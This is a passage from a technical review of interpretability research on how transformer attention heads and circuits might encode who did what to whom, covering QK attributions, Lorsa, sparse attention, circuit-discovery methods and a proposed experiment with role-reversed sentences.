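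They also found support for this account that does not depend on the autoencoder. The eigenvalues of W_QK are mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. Roughly, a positive eigenvalue means that the score rises when the two positions share a component, and a negative one means that it falls. A concordance head's matrix therefore tends to give higher scores when the query and key are similar.

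In this case, neither position has to represent the fit between banana and yellow before attention compares them. Some of the model's knowledge that bananas are yellow may be in the QK matrices, which determine how the two features interact. This supports the routing claim's emphasis on attention. But the result becomes an ordinary feature at a single position, as in the weak version. That feature represents a plausible property but not the thing that has it, which is indicated by the edge from "banana". The middle version fits less well, because the heads compare the meanings of the two words rather than address-like codes.

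The heads check whether two things go together, which is easier than working out who did what to whom. Checking plausibility can't identify the agent in a reversible sentence such as "The tiger punched the panther." Kamath and colleagues call their conclusion preliminary and don't yet know what range of properties these heads can check.

### Competition between positions

QK attributions explain a head's attention score for a position, but how much the head copies from that position depends on the attention weight, which softmax computes from the scores of all positions. Take an invented example that considers only the two nouns in a sentence. A head at the end of the text gives "tiger" a score of 2 whether the sentence is active or passive, but it gives "panther" a score of 0 in the active sentence and 4 in the passive, where "panther" follows "by". The weight on "tiger" therefore falls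 from about 0.88 in the active sentence to 0.12 in the passive, although its score is the same in both.

| First sentence | Score of "tiger" | Score of "panther" | Weight on "tiger" | Weight on "panther" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tiger punched the panther. | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% |
| The tiger was punched by the panther. | 2 | 4 | 12% | 88% |

The QK attributions for "tiger" could be identical in the two sentences, even though the head almost stops attending to it in the second. The attributions for "panther" explain the drop. Identical attributions for "tiger" could well occur in a real model, because the causal mask lets only the second noun's features differ between the sentences.

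Kamath and colleagues can compute attributions for every position, including the negative ones that keep a head from attending somewhere. But they have no automatic way to find the important ones, so someone has to look through the positions by hand. This is easy in a short sentence, but a long text may have thousands of competing tokens.

### Searching for the codes that match

If an autoencoder has no feature for the code that links two items, the code's effect on attention appears in the error terms. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes a method that does not need a feature dictionary. The researcher chooses a property, such as an item's place in a list, and the method finds the directions in a head's queries and keys that the head uses to match that property.

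A query q and a key k are short vectors, so qkᵀ is a grid that contains every product of an entry of q with an entry of k. The researchers average this grid over many pairs in which the property matches, which gives C⁺, and over many pairs in which it differs, which gives C⁻. They keep everything else about the keys the same. The contrastive covariance is the difference:

ΔC = C⁺ − C⁻

For example, suppose q and k each have two entries, one for an item's order and one for its type, and each entry is 1 or −1. The product of the two order entries is 1 when the orders match and −1 when they differ. The other three products have the same average in both sets, so they cancel. ΔC has a 2 in the cell for order and zeros everywhere else.

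In a real head, a property can occupy several dimensions in unknown directions. The researchers find these directions by applying singular value decomposition to ΔC, which breaks the matrix into components ordered by size. Each component pairs one direction in the queries with one in the keys. The researchers measure how many dimensions the property occupies by counting the components needed to account for 99 per cent of the sum of ΔC's squared entries.

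The first tests of the method used single attention heads trained to pick one of 16 items and report its label. Each item had two hidden properties, and the query contained the same two properties in a different encoding. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for both properties as long as the head had enough room to represent them separately. Swapping both properties' coordinates between two items' keys moved all the attention from one item to the other.

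When the two properties needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into shared directions, and the method no longer recovered the right numbers. No one knows how often this happens in large models. The researchers also point out that they decide in advance what counts as a property, and a head may divide the information differently. In the toy heads with enough dimensions, each property split into smaller independent parts.

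### Order and identity in the QK circuit

In the same paper, the researchers looked for two of the binding mechanisms described earlier, the positional and lexical pointers. They gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct 3,000 texts that each listed nine objects in nine boxes, followed by a question about where one of the objects was. They selected the nine heads that attended to the right box at least 30 per cent of the time. In each head, they compared the query at the last token with the keys at the box labels.

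| Property | Matching key | Non-matching key | Dimensions, in most heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | the box with the same place in the list as the object | a box with another place | 2 or 3 |
| Lexical identity | the box of the object in the question | the same box in a copy of the text with a different object | 9 or 10 |

The order test varied the order of the list while the question always named the same object. In the lexical test, the second text replaced the object in both the list and the question, for example "jam" with "pen", so the box stayed in the same position. Each head has 128 query dimensions, and the two properties together usually take up no more than 13 of them.

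The researchers then took 1,000 other texts and swapped part of the key at the right box with the same part of the key at a randomly chosen wrong box. Swapping either the order part or the lexical part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random parts of the same size had almost no effect. The questions in these texts named objects that the researchers had not used to find the order directions, so the order code is not specific to particular words. They ran a similar test on Qwen 3-4B Instruct.

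These results support the middle version of the routing claim more directly than most earlier binding experiments did, which changed whole vectors or parts of the residual stream. Here the researchers changed the codes inside individual heads, and attention followed the codes to another box. The experiments measured attention but not whether the model's answer also changed.

Because a score is linear in the query, the researchers could also calculate how much of it these codes explain. They split the query into an order part, a lexical part and a remainder:

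q = q_order + q_lexical + q_rest

The dot product of each part of the query with a key is that part's contribution to the score. In the published example, the order and lexical parts leave some of the score unexplained. The paper doesn't give an overall percentage, so the unexplained share in general is unknown.

This head seemed to rely more on the lexical part than on the order part, but that may be because the lexical part has more dimensions. The breakdown also showed small mistakes that the final attention weights could hide. The order part wrongly favoured one box and the lexical part another.

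A further test, on lists of fruits, animals and other categories, also left something unexplained. In heads that attend to the items in a requested category, the researchers found that each of five categories took up a single dimension. Exchanging the part made up of these five dimensions moved much more attention than exchanging a random part, but not all of it, which suggests that the heads also use information the researchers had not specified in advance.

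### Replacing heads with smaller ones

These methods all study the model's existing heads, but one head can do several unrelated things, and several heads can share a single function. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition. They cite an earlier study that tried to interpret every head in GPT-2 and failed for more than 90 per cent of them.

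Their alternative, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, does for attention what a transcoder does for an MLP. It replaces each attention layer with thousands of small heads, trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each small head reads one direction at the source positions and writes one direction at the receiving position. Its activity at position i is therefore a single number:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

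Here w is the direction the head reads. The terms of this sum show how much each earlier token contributed. At each token position, Lorsa uses only the most active heads.

| For each layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active at a token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |

He and colleagues compared the Lorsa heads for Pythia-160M with features from autoencoders trained on the attention output, on a standard automated test of how well a description explains a component's activity. Lorsa did better in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", a function that the original model divides almost equally between two heads. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to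 functions spread over several original heads.

Some Lorsa heads in Llama-3.1-8B retrieve numbers for addition. For "36+62=", three heads bring information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. So information about one item can be spread over several connections, even when the heads are small and readable.

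The method's main weakness for explaining where heads attend is that Lorsa heads share QK circuits, in groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama (last row of the table). Lorsa therefore separates what the heads copy more thoroughly than what determines where they attend. He et al. kept the QK circuits as large as in the original heads because performance dropped significantly with smaller ones. They suggest that matching may need several dimensions, which would be consistent with the 9 or 10 dimensions for lexical identity. In an update on Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers list how many dimensions an attention feature needs in its QK circuit as an open question.

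Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers, with one head's output forming part of another's query or key, also failed. This matters for relations because one head usually has to copy the codes used for binding before another can match them. Most of the Lorsa heads were inactive, as were most features in the autoencoders trained on attention output. The two methods' errors were correlated, so they may be missing some of the same information.

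The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, which developed Lorsa, has since combined it with transcoders in "complete replacement models", which replace both the attention layers and the MLPs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes a tool for building attribution graphs from a model of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. Lorsa heads appear in these graphs as nodes alongside the transcoder features. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to its attention, and the individual features with the largest total contributions.

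A graph of this kind could show both that an answer came from "panther" and which features led a head to attend there. But replacing attention adds errors to those from the transcoders, so an edge in the graph still needs testing in the original model, especially if the replacement attends to different positions.

### Training a model to use fewer connections

Another approach changes the model so that its attention is easier to explain. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continue training an existing model with a gate on every connection between two positions. Each gate is open or closed, and the query and key determine the probability that it is open. The training minimizes the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's loss, which measures its errors in predicting the next token, near a chosen target.

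| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the original model | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss for the sparse model | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Connections still active | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both sparse models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Draye and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 64-token texts, where 0.22 per cent is fewer than ten active connections per head for the whole text. A closed gate sets an attention weight to zero without increasing the others, so a head can give every token zero weight and doesn't need an attention sink.

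When GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters, 9 heads in the sparse model accounted for 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions and compared ten pruned attribution graphs. Accounting for 90 per cent of an edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model. Computing the attributions for a graph took several minutes instead of several hours.

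One graph was examined in detail, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model continues with "small". Five heads carried 80 per cent of the effect of the "large" features on the output in the sparse model, compared with more than forty in the original. All five heads read from "large" and wrote to the last position. Their keys depended mainly on features for "opposite" and "large", and their queries on features for bracketed tokens.

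Kamath and colleagues had studied a French version of this prompt, which asks for the opposite of "petit", in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to suggest synonyms of "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Draye and colleagues say their results agree with this work. Both studies found that a small set of heads carries the change from a word to its opposite, but the information that the prompt asks for an opposite acts mainly through the queries in Claude 3.5 Haiku and mainly through the keys in the model Draye and colleagues studied.

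The savings in the sparse model do not show that the original GPT-2 computes its answers the same way. A similar loss means the two models predict text about equally well, but the extra training may have changed which connections the sparse model uses. A simple route from "panther" to the answer in a sparse model would be a good hypothesis about the original, but researchers would still need to test it by intervening on the same heads and positions in the original.

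## Can circuits traced across positions recover predicate-argument structure?

An explanation of one attention score covers only one link between two tokens. To recover who punched whom, researchers would need a set of links that connects the punching with both participants, and evidence that the model uses the same set whenever a sentence has this structure. Such a set would be a circuit, a part of a model's computation that accounts for its behaviour on some task. Researchers have traced circuits for several grammatical tasks, but some of these tasks appear to test thematic roles and actually test something else.

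### Five tests for a recovered structure

A circuit for who did what to whom should pass five tests:

1. Reversal: it differs between "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger".
2. Voice: it stays the same between "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther was punched by the tiger".
3. New words: it carries over to nouns and verbs that the researchers did not use to find it.
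4. Editing: changing it changes which participant the model names as the agent.
5. Embedding: it survives embedded clauses, as in "The tiger that the lion chased punched the panther".

Much simpler structures can pass some of these tests. A record of which noun came first passes the reversal test but fails the voice test. A record that a punching involved a tiger and a panther passes the voice test but fails the reversal test. The finished answer "tiger" at the last position passes both, and editing it changes the answer, but it doesn't carry over to sentences about lawyers. Only the editing test would expose a head that attends to agents without affecting any answer. The embedding test catches rules such as "take the nearest noun before the verb, or the noun after 'by' in a passive". This rule works for single clauses, but in the example above it picks out the lion as the one who punched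 the panther.

In the voice test, the circuit should assign the agent role to the same participant in the active and the passive. The test can't require identical edges in a model with a causal mask, because the agent comes before the verb in the active and after it in the passive, and only the later token can attend to the earlier one.

Researchers can look for such a circuit only where the model answers correctly, and embedded clauses can be hard for models. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) includes a question about who read rights to a mailman. The correct answer is a teacher, but Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer, and its reasoning included the false claim that the sentence contained no such action.

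### Why edges need positions

An edge in a circuit connects two components, such as an attention head and a later MLP. Automatic methods for finding circuits usually sum each edge's importance over all token positions, which discards the information most useful for identifying roles. Suppose the same head retrieves the agent after "The tiger punched the panther" and after "The tiger was punched by the panther". It copies from position 2 in the first sentence and position 7 in the second. A circuit that lists only the head would be the same for both sentences, even though the agents differ.

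*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad et al., 2025) shows that adding up an edge's scores across positions can also give the wrong circuit. In an invented example, an edge that scores 100 at one position and −95 at another totals 5, so it ranks below an edge that scores 10 at a single position. The sum can also rank an edge too high. An edge that scores 4 at each of 30 positions totals 120, which puts it above an edge that scores 100 at the one position that matters.

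Haklay and colleagues measured both errors in GPT-2 Small. Letting scores of opposite sign cancel changed 17.1 per cent of the edges in the top 1 per cent, while rankings that used the same method on different subsets of the data differed by only 3.9 per cent. The error that favours edges with many small effects changed 17.5 per cent of the top edges, compared with a 3.6 per cent difference between subsets.

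Haklay and colleagues extend edge attribution patching, a fast approximation of activation patching. The standard method takes the difference in one component's output between two inputs and multiplies it by the gradient of the answer's score with respect to the next component's input. This works only if both components are at the same position. For attention between positions, they calculate how a head's output would change if one value vector, one key or the query came from the other input, and multiply that change by the gradient.

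A new key or query also changes the softmax weights, so an edge can show that a token affected where a head attends. Attribution graphs with frozen attention leave out this effect. But the nodes are whole heads and MLPs, so an edge doesn't show which features were responsible.

One task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 41. Circuits that distinguish between token positions matched GPT-2 Small's answers about as well as circuits that don't, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. The position-specific circuits also reached high accuracy at much smaller sizes on two other tasks, including one about gender bias in Llama-3-8B.

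Positions are easy to compare when every sentence has the same length. For texts of varying length, Haklay and colleagues used a schema, which divides each text into labelled spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can count as the same position. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply the schemas. When Claude was also told which tokens most influenced the model being studied, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those based on human-written schemas.

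But the spans have to come in the same order in every example. The agent comes before the patient in an active sentence and after it in a passive one, so a schema with these two labels can't cover both voices. Researchers would have to find a circuit for each voice and compare them.

### Giver, receiver or repeated name?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studies one of the best-known circuits, which GPT-2 Small uses to complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task seems to test whether the model can tell who gives and who receives.

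However, John appears twice in the prompt and Mary only once, and the circuit finds the answer by detecting the repeated name and choosing the other one. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, and a single layer with two attention heads and no MLP solved it perfectly.

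The circuit isn't evidence about roles, because avoiding the repeated name gives the right answer even when the roles change. In the passive version, "When Mary and John went to the store, John was given a drink by", the answer is still "Mary", but she is now the giver instead of the recipient. A fairer prompt would mention each person once before the question, as in "Mary gave John a drink. The one who received it was".

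### How a model carries number from subject to verb

Subject-verb agreement is a better test of structure. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Marks and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to trace agreement circuits of fewer than 250 nodes each in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found a much smaller circuit in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers with eight heads each. They found the circuit using 400 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and tested it on 192 other pairs.

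Their basic measure is the agreement gap, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "is" to the probability of "are". It averages 3.48 on the original sentences, meaning the right form is about 32 times as likely as the wrong one, and −3.48 on the counterparts. They then intervene in two ways.

To measure necessity, they replace the circuit's activations with average values, which removes information about the particular sentence. The gap falls from 3.48 to 0.76, so necessity is (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48, or 78 per cent. To measure sufficiency, they insert the circuit's activations from the sentence with the other number. The gap changes to −2.29. A full reversal would take it from 3.48 to −3.48, so sufficiency is (3.48 + 2.29) / 6.96, or 83 per cent.

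The circuit that gives these results consists of 18 MLP neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject respond strongly to plural nouns and hardly at all to singular nouns or other words. Head 7 in layer 13 carries this information to the last position, where eight neurons affect the choice of verb. Three promote the right form and five oppose it. Disabling those five raises the agreement gap by about 25 per cent.

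Yao and colleagues drew the circuit from a larger set of components, which includes the same head and about 6,000 times as many neurons. The full set was 83 per cent necessary and 88 per cent sufficient, only slightly more than the circuit. They chose some of the neurons by hand and don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. A second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

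A single direction in the main head's 256-dimensional value output accounts for nearly all of the head's effect on agreement. The researchers found it by training a search for one direction whose replacement changes the verb. This direction alone was about 71 per cent necessary and sufficient, slightly more than the whole head. Intervening on the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect on agreement.

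### Does the agreement circuit generalise?

The researchers found the circuit using sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on others.

| Text before the verb | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| Relative clause about its own subject | The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| Relative clause about its own object | The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
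| Subject only | The guard | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73% | 82% |

The circuit also worked for new subjects and new verbs, with sufficiency of 82 and 85 per cent. It failed most clearly when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", where sufficiency fell to 42 per cent. The eight neurons at the last position may depend partly on the last word being a noun.

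The results for "The guard that the doctor liked" are encouraging for the embedding test. The noun nearest the main verb is "doctor", the subject of "liked", yet the circuit still carries the grammatical number of "guard". So a similar circuit could perhaps distinguish the tiger that punched from the lion that chased.

### The heads change while the behaviour stays

Yao and colleagues also tracked agreement during training. In the table, a head's score is the lower of its necessity and sufficiency. The last column gives the estimated number of neurons at the subject needed for both measures to reach 50 per cent.

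| Training step | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4% | 3.5% or less | 555 |
| 5,000 | 51.2% | 11.5% | 83 |
| 8,000 | 42.8% | 21.6% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 24.5% | 41.1% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 8.5% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 67.1% | 31 |

The model had learned agreement by step 2,000, when it got both sentences right in 99.0 per cent of pairs. It still did so in 94.8 per cent at the end of training, but by then a different head had taken over. Many of the neurons stayed the same and gradually began to send their information through the new head. The most important head changed in six of the ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points.

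A particular head is therefore a poor unit for describing a relation. Both heads in the table carry grammatical number from the subject to the last position, so the link between these positions remained after the head that first provided it stopped doing so. By the end of training, part of the information also passed through the preposition, and the main head's link from there had about half as much effect as its link from the subject.

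### A subject is not always an agent

The agreement circuit moves a noun's number, singular or plural, along a grammatical link. Number is a property of that one noun, and the model stores it as an ordinary direction at the noun's position. "The keys" is plural regardless of the rest of the sentence, but whether something is an agent depends on its relation to an event.

The subject can also be either an agent or a patient. "The tigers near the panther" can continue with "punch him" or "are punched by him", and the verb is plural in both cases. At the point where the circuit acts, the text does not yet determine which role the tigers have.

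The minimal pairs also reveal little about how the head comes to attend to the subject. Both sentences in a pair have their subject in the same place, so this process is probably much the same in both, and exchanging activations mostly shows how information about number passes along the link. The method that ranks the neurons also holds attention weights fixed when it computes gradients, so it would give no credit to a neuron that affected agreement only by directing the head to the subject.

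For the routing claim, the missing explanation of why the head attends to the subject is the most interesting part. A study could vary the subject's position across sentences while keeping its grammatical number fixed, then use QK attributions to look for that explanation.

### Circuits for goals, instruments and times

Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, studied semantic roles directly, another name for thematic roles. They gave three Pythia models and a Llama model with about a billion parameters pairs of prompts such as these:

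- "The courier delivered the package to the", which should continue with a goal, such as "office"
- "The courier delivered the package with the", which should continue with an instrument, such as "truck"

The eight roles were beneficiary, instrument, goal, source, path, location, time and topic, and did not include agent or patient. The researchers kept only pairs where the model predicted the right noun in both versions, which left roughly 6,000 to 8,000 per model. They then used a form of edge attribution patching to find the 200 edges that mattered most for each role.

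The prompts differ only in the preposition, which is a serious limitation. A model could learn that places tend to follow "to the" and tools "with the", without using the courier, the package or the delivery. In one published example, "The driver sent the wall to the", the right answer is again "office", and it's hard to see how a model could infer this from the event. The answer is also a new word, so the model doesn't have to identify which of two participants already in the text fills a role.

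Aljaafari and colleagues tested whether the circuits depend on a particular preposition by replacing "in the" with phrases such as "near the", and "with the" with phrases such as "using the". The circuits' faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's performance they preserve, rose by 0.02 for instruments and fell by 0.05 for locations. This suggests that the circuits respond to more than one phrase, but the phrase alone could still be enough to predict a place, because phrases like "in the" and "near the" all introduce places.

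A stronger test would keep the preposition the same and change the role it marks. The researchers note that "with" can introduce a companion as well as an instrument. If a model used different circuits for "He ate the pasta with a fork" and "He ate the pasta with a friend", the preposition could not explain the difference.

### How concentrated are the role circuits?

In Pythia-1B, the 20 most important components for each role hold about 90 per cent of the attribution within the circuit. This is less concentrated than it sounds, because a circuit has only 31 to 36 components by the end of training, and 20 is more than half of them. The whole model has 144 components, made up of 128 heads and 16 MLPs.

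Aljaafari and colleagues also drew smaller circuits of 18 to 22 components, of which only two to seven were attention heads. Most of the rest were MLPs, so nearly every circuit included most of the model's MLPs. Two late attention heads appeared in at least seven of the eight circuits. They may have a general function, such as moving information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts a noun. For goals and paths, the researchers suggest that the model mainly recognises typical phrases.

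The published circuits also identify heads but not the positions they connect. A head that attends from "the" to "delivered" would be evidence of a link with the event, while one that attends to "with" could just be reading the preposition.

The comparison between models used the 30 most important components in each. Overlap is the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

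| Models | Overlap of components | Overlap of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Pythia-14M and Pythia-1B | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B | 0.42 | 0.17 |
| Pythia-1B and Llama-1B | 0.51 | 0.14 |

Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that models reuse similar components but connect them differently. The numbers don't establish this, because heads are numbered arbitrarily. There is no reason to expect head 2 in layer 12 to do the same thing in two different models. MLPs are easier to match, at least by depth, and Pythia-1B and Llama-1B both have 16 layers. If both lists contained all 16 MLPs, the input and the output, and no heads in common, they would share 18 of 42 items, an overlap of 0.43. Much of the 0.51 could therefore come from the models having the same number of layers.

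The study also reports that the circuit for instruments became indispensable by step 32 of 143,000 in training. This is hard to interpret because a model can do very little at that stage. Yao and colleagues excluded such early checkpoints from their comparison of heads because dividing by an effect close to zero gives unstable results.

Results for times and places might not apply to agents. In the small models that Griffiths and Musolesi trained, disabling the neurons selective for time hurt performance at every model size, unlike disabling those selective for agents.

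### Scores on the five tests

The table scores each circuit as evidence about agents and patients. Indirect object identification appears once because Haklay and colleagues also used it.

| Circuit | Reversal | Voice | New words | Editing | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects (Wang and colleagues, Haklay and colleagues) | fails, follows the repeated name | not tested | other names only | changes a name, not a role | not tested |
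| Agreement (Marks and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | number at most | number at most | number at most |
| Agreement (Yao and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | passes for number | changes the verb form | passes for number |
| Semantic roles (Aljaafari and colleagues) | not tested | not tested | partly, for prepositions | no agent to change | not tested |

None of these circuits passes a test for distinguishing agents from patients, mostly because the researchers were studying other things. The BERT head that Denning and colleagues found does better on tests of role reversal and grammatical voice, but nobody has edited the head to see whether BERT's answers change.

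### An experiment with role-reversed sentences

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of attribution graphs for role-reversed sentences, although some may exist, since public tools make such graphs easy to produce. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) points to circuit-tracer, an open-source program that computes them. The following experiment would use the graphs to find candidate circuits, then test those circuits with interventions.

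The researchers would use the sentences about the tiger and the panther, in both noun orders and both voices. Each of these four sentences would come before "The one who threw the punch was the" and, separately, "The one who took the punch was the". With the second ending, a head that always copies the agent would give the wrong answer. Ten animals form 45 pairs, which gives 360 prompts at eight per pair. The researchers would keep only pairs where the model gets all eight prompts right. A model that chose at random between the two animals would do so for one pair in 256. The researchers would look for circuits using the 15 pairs formed by six of the animals, and test them on the six pairs formed by the other four.

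The next step would be to compute attribution graphs, head loadings and QK attributions for the remaining prompts. The graphs need positions, and active and passive sentences need separate schemas. Reading hundreds of graphs by hand would take a long time. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that groups a graph's nodes and writes a description of each group. However, the nodes in its experiments are input tokens, MLP neurons and outputs, so researchers would still have to analyse attention separately.

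They would then make three edits to the model's run on a sentence:

- **Attention weights:** in the heads that carry the answer to the last position, exchange the weights on "tiger" and "panther", without changing the vectors there.
- **Codes:** exchange only the parts of the two nouns' keys that these heads match with the query, without changing what the heads copy.
- **Slots:** at the full stop, exchange the contents of the agent and patient slots, so that A₁·tiger + A₂·panther becomes A₁·panther + A₂·tiger. The matrices A₁ and A₂ would come from sentences about other animals.

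The three versions of the routing claim predict different results. The table's predictions for the weak version are based on the assumption that the model stores the roles at the full stop.

| Measurement or edit | Strong version | Middle version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence of "was" and "by" with attention frozen | almost none | almost none | clear, through role features |
| Main terms in the QK attributions | voice and word order | matching codes | role features |
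| Exchange attention weights | answer changes | answer changes | little effect |
| Exchange codes | no codes to exchange | answer changes | little effect |
| Exchange slots | no slots to exchange | no slots to exchange | answer changes |

Other heads might compensate for a changed attention weight, so the researchers would have to edit several heads together or freeze the rest. They would also have to repeat the edits at different layers, since swapping codes in early layers and swapping slots in late layers might both work in the same model.

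For the embedding test, the researchers would give the same model the sentence "The tiger that the lion chased punched the panther" and a question about the punch or the chase. They would then edit the structure for the punch so that the panther becomes its agent. The model should now answer that the panther threw the punch but still answer that the lion did the chasing, which would show that it represents the agents of the two events separately. If both answers change, the edit has probably altered a general mark for agents.
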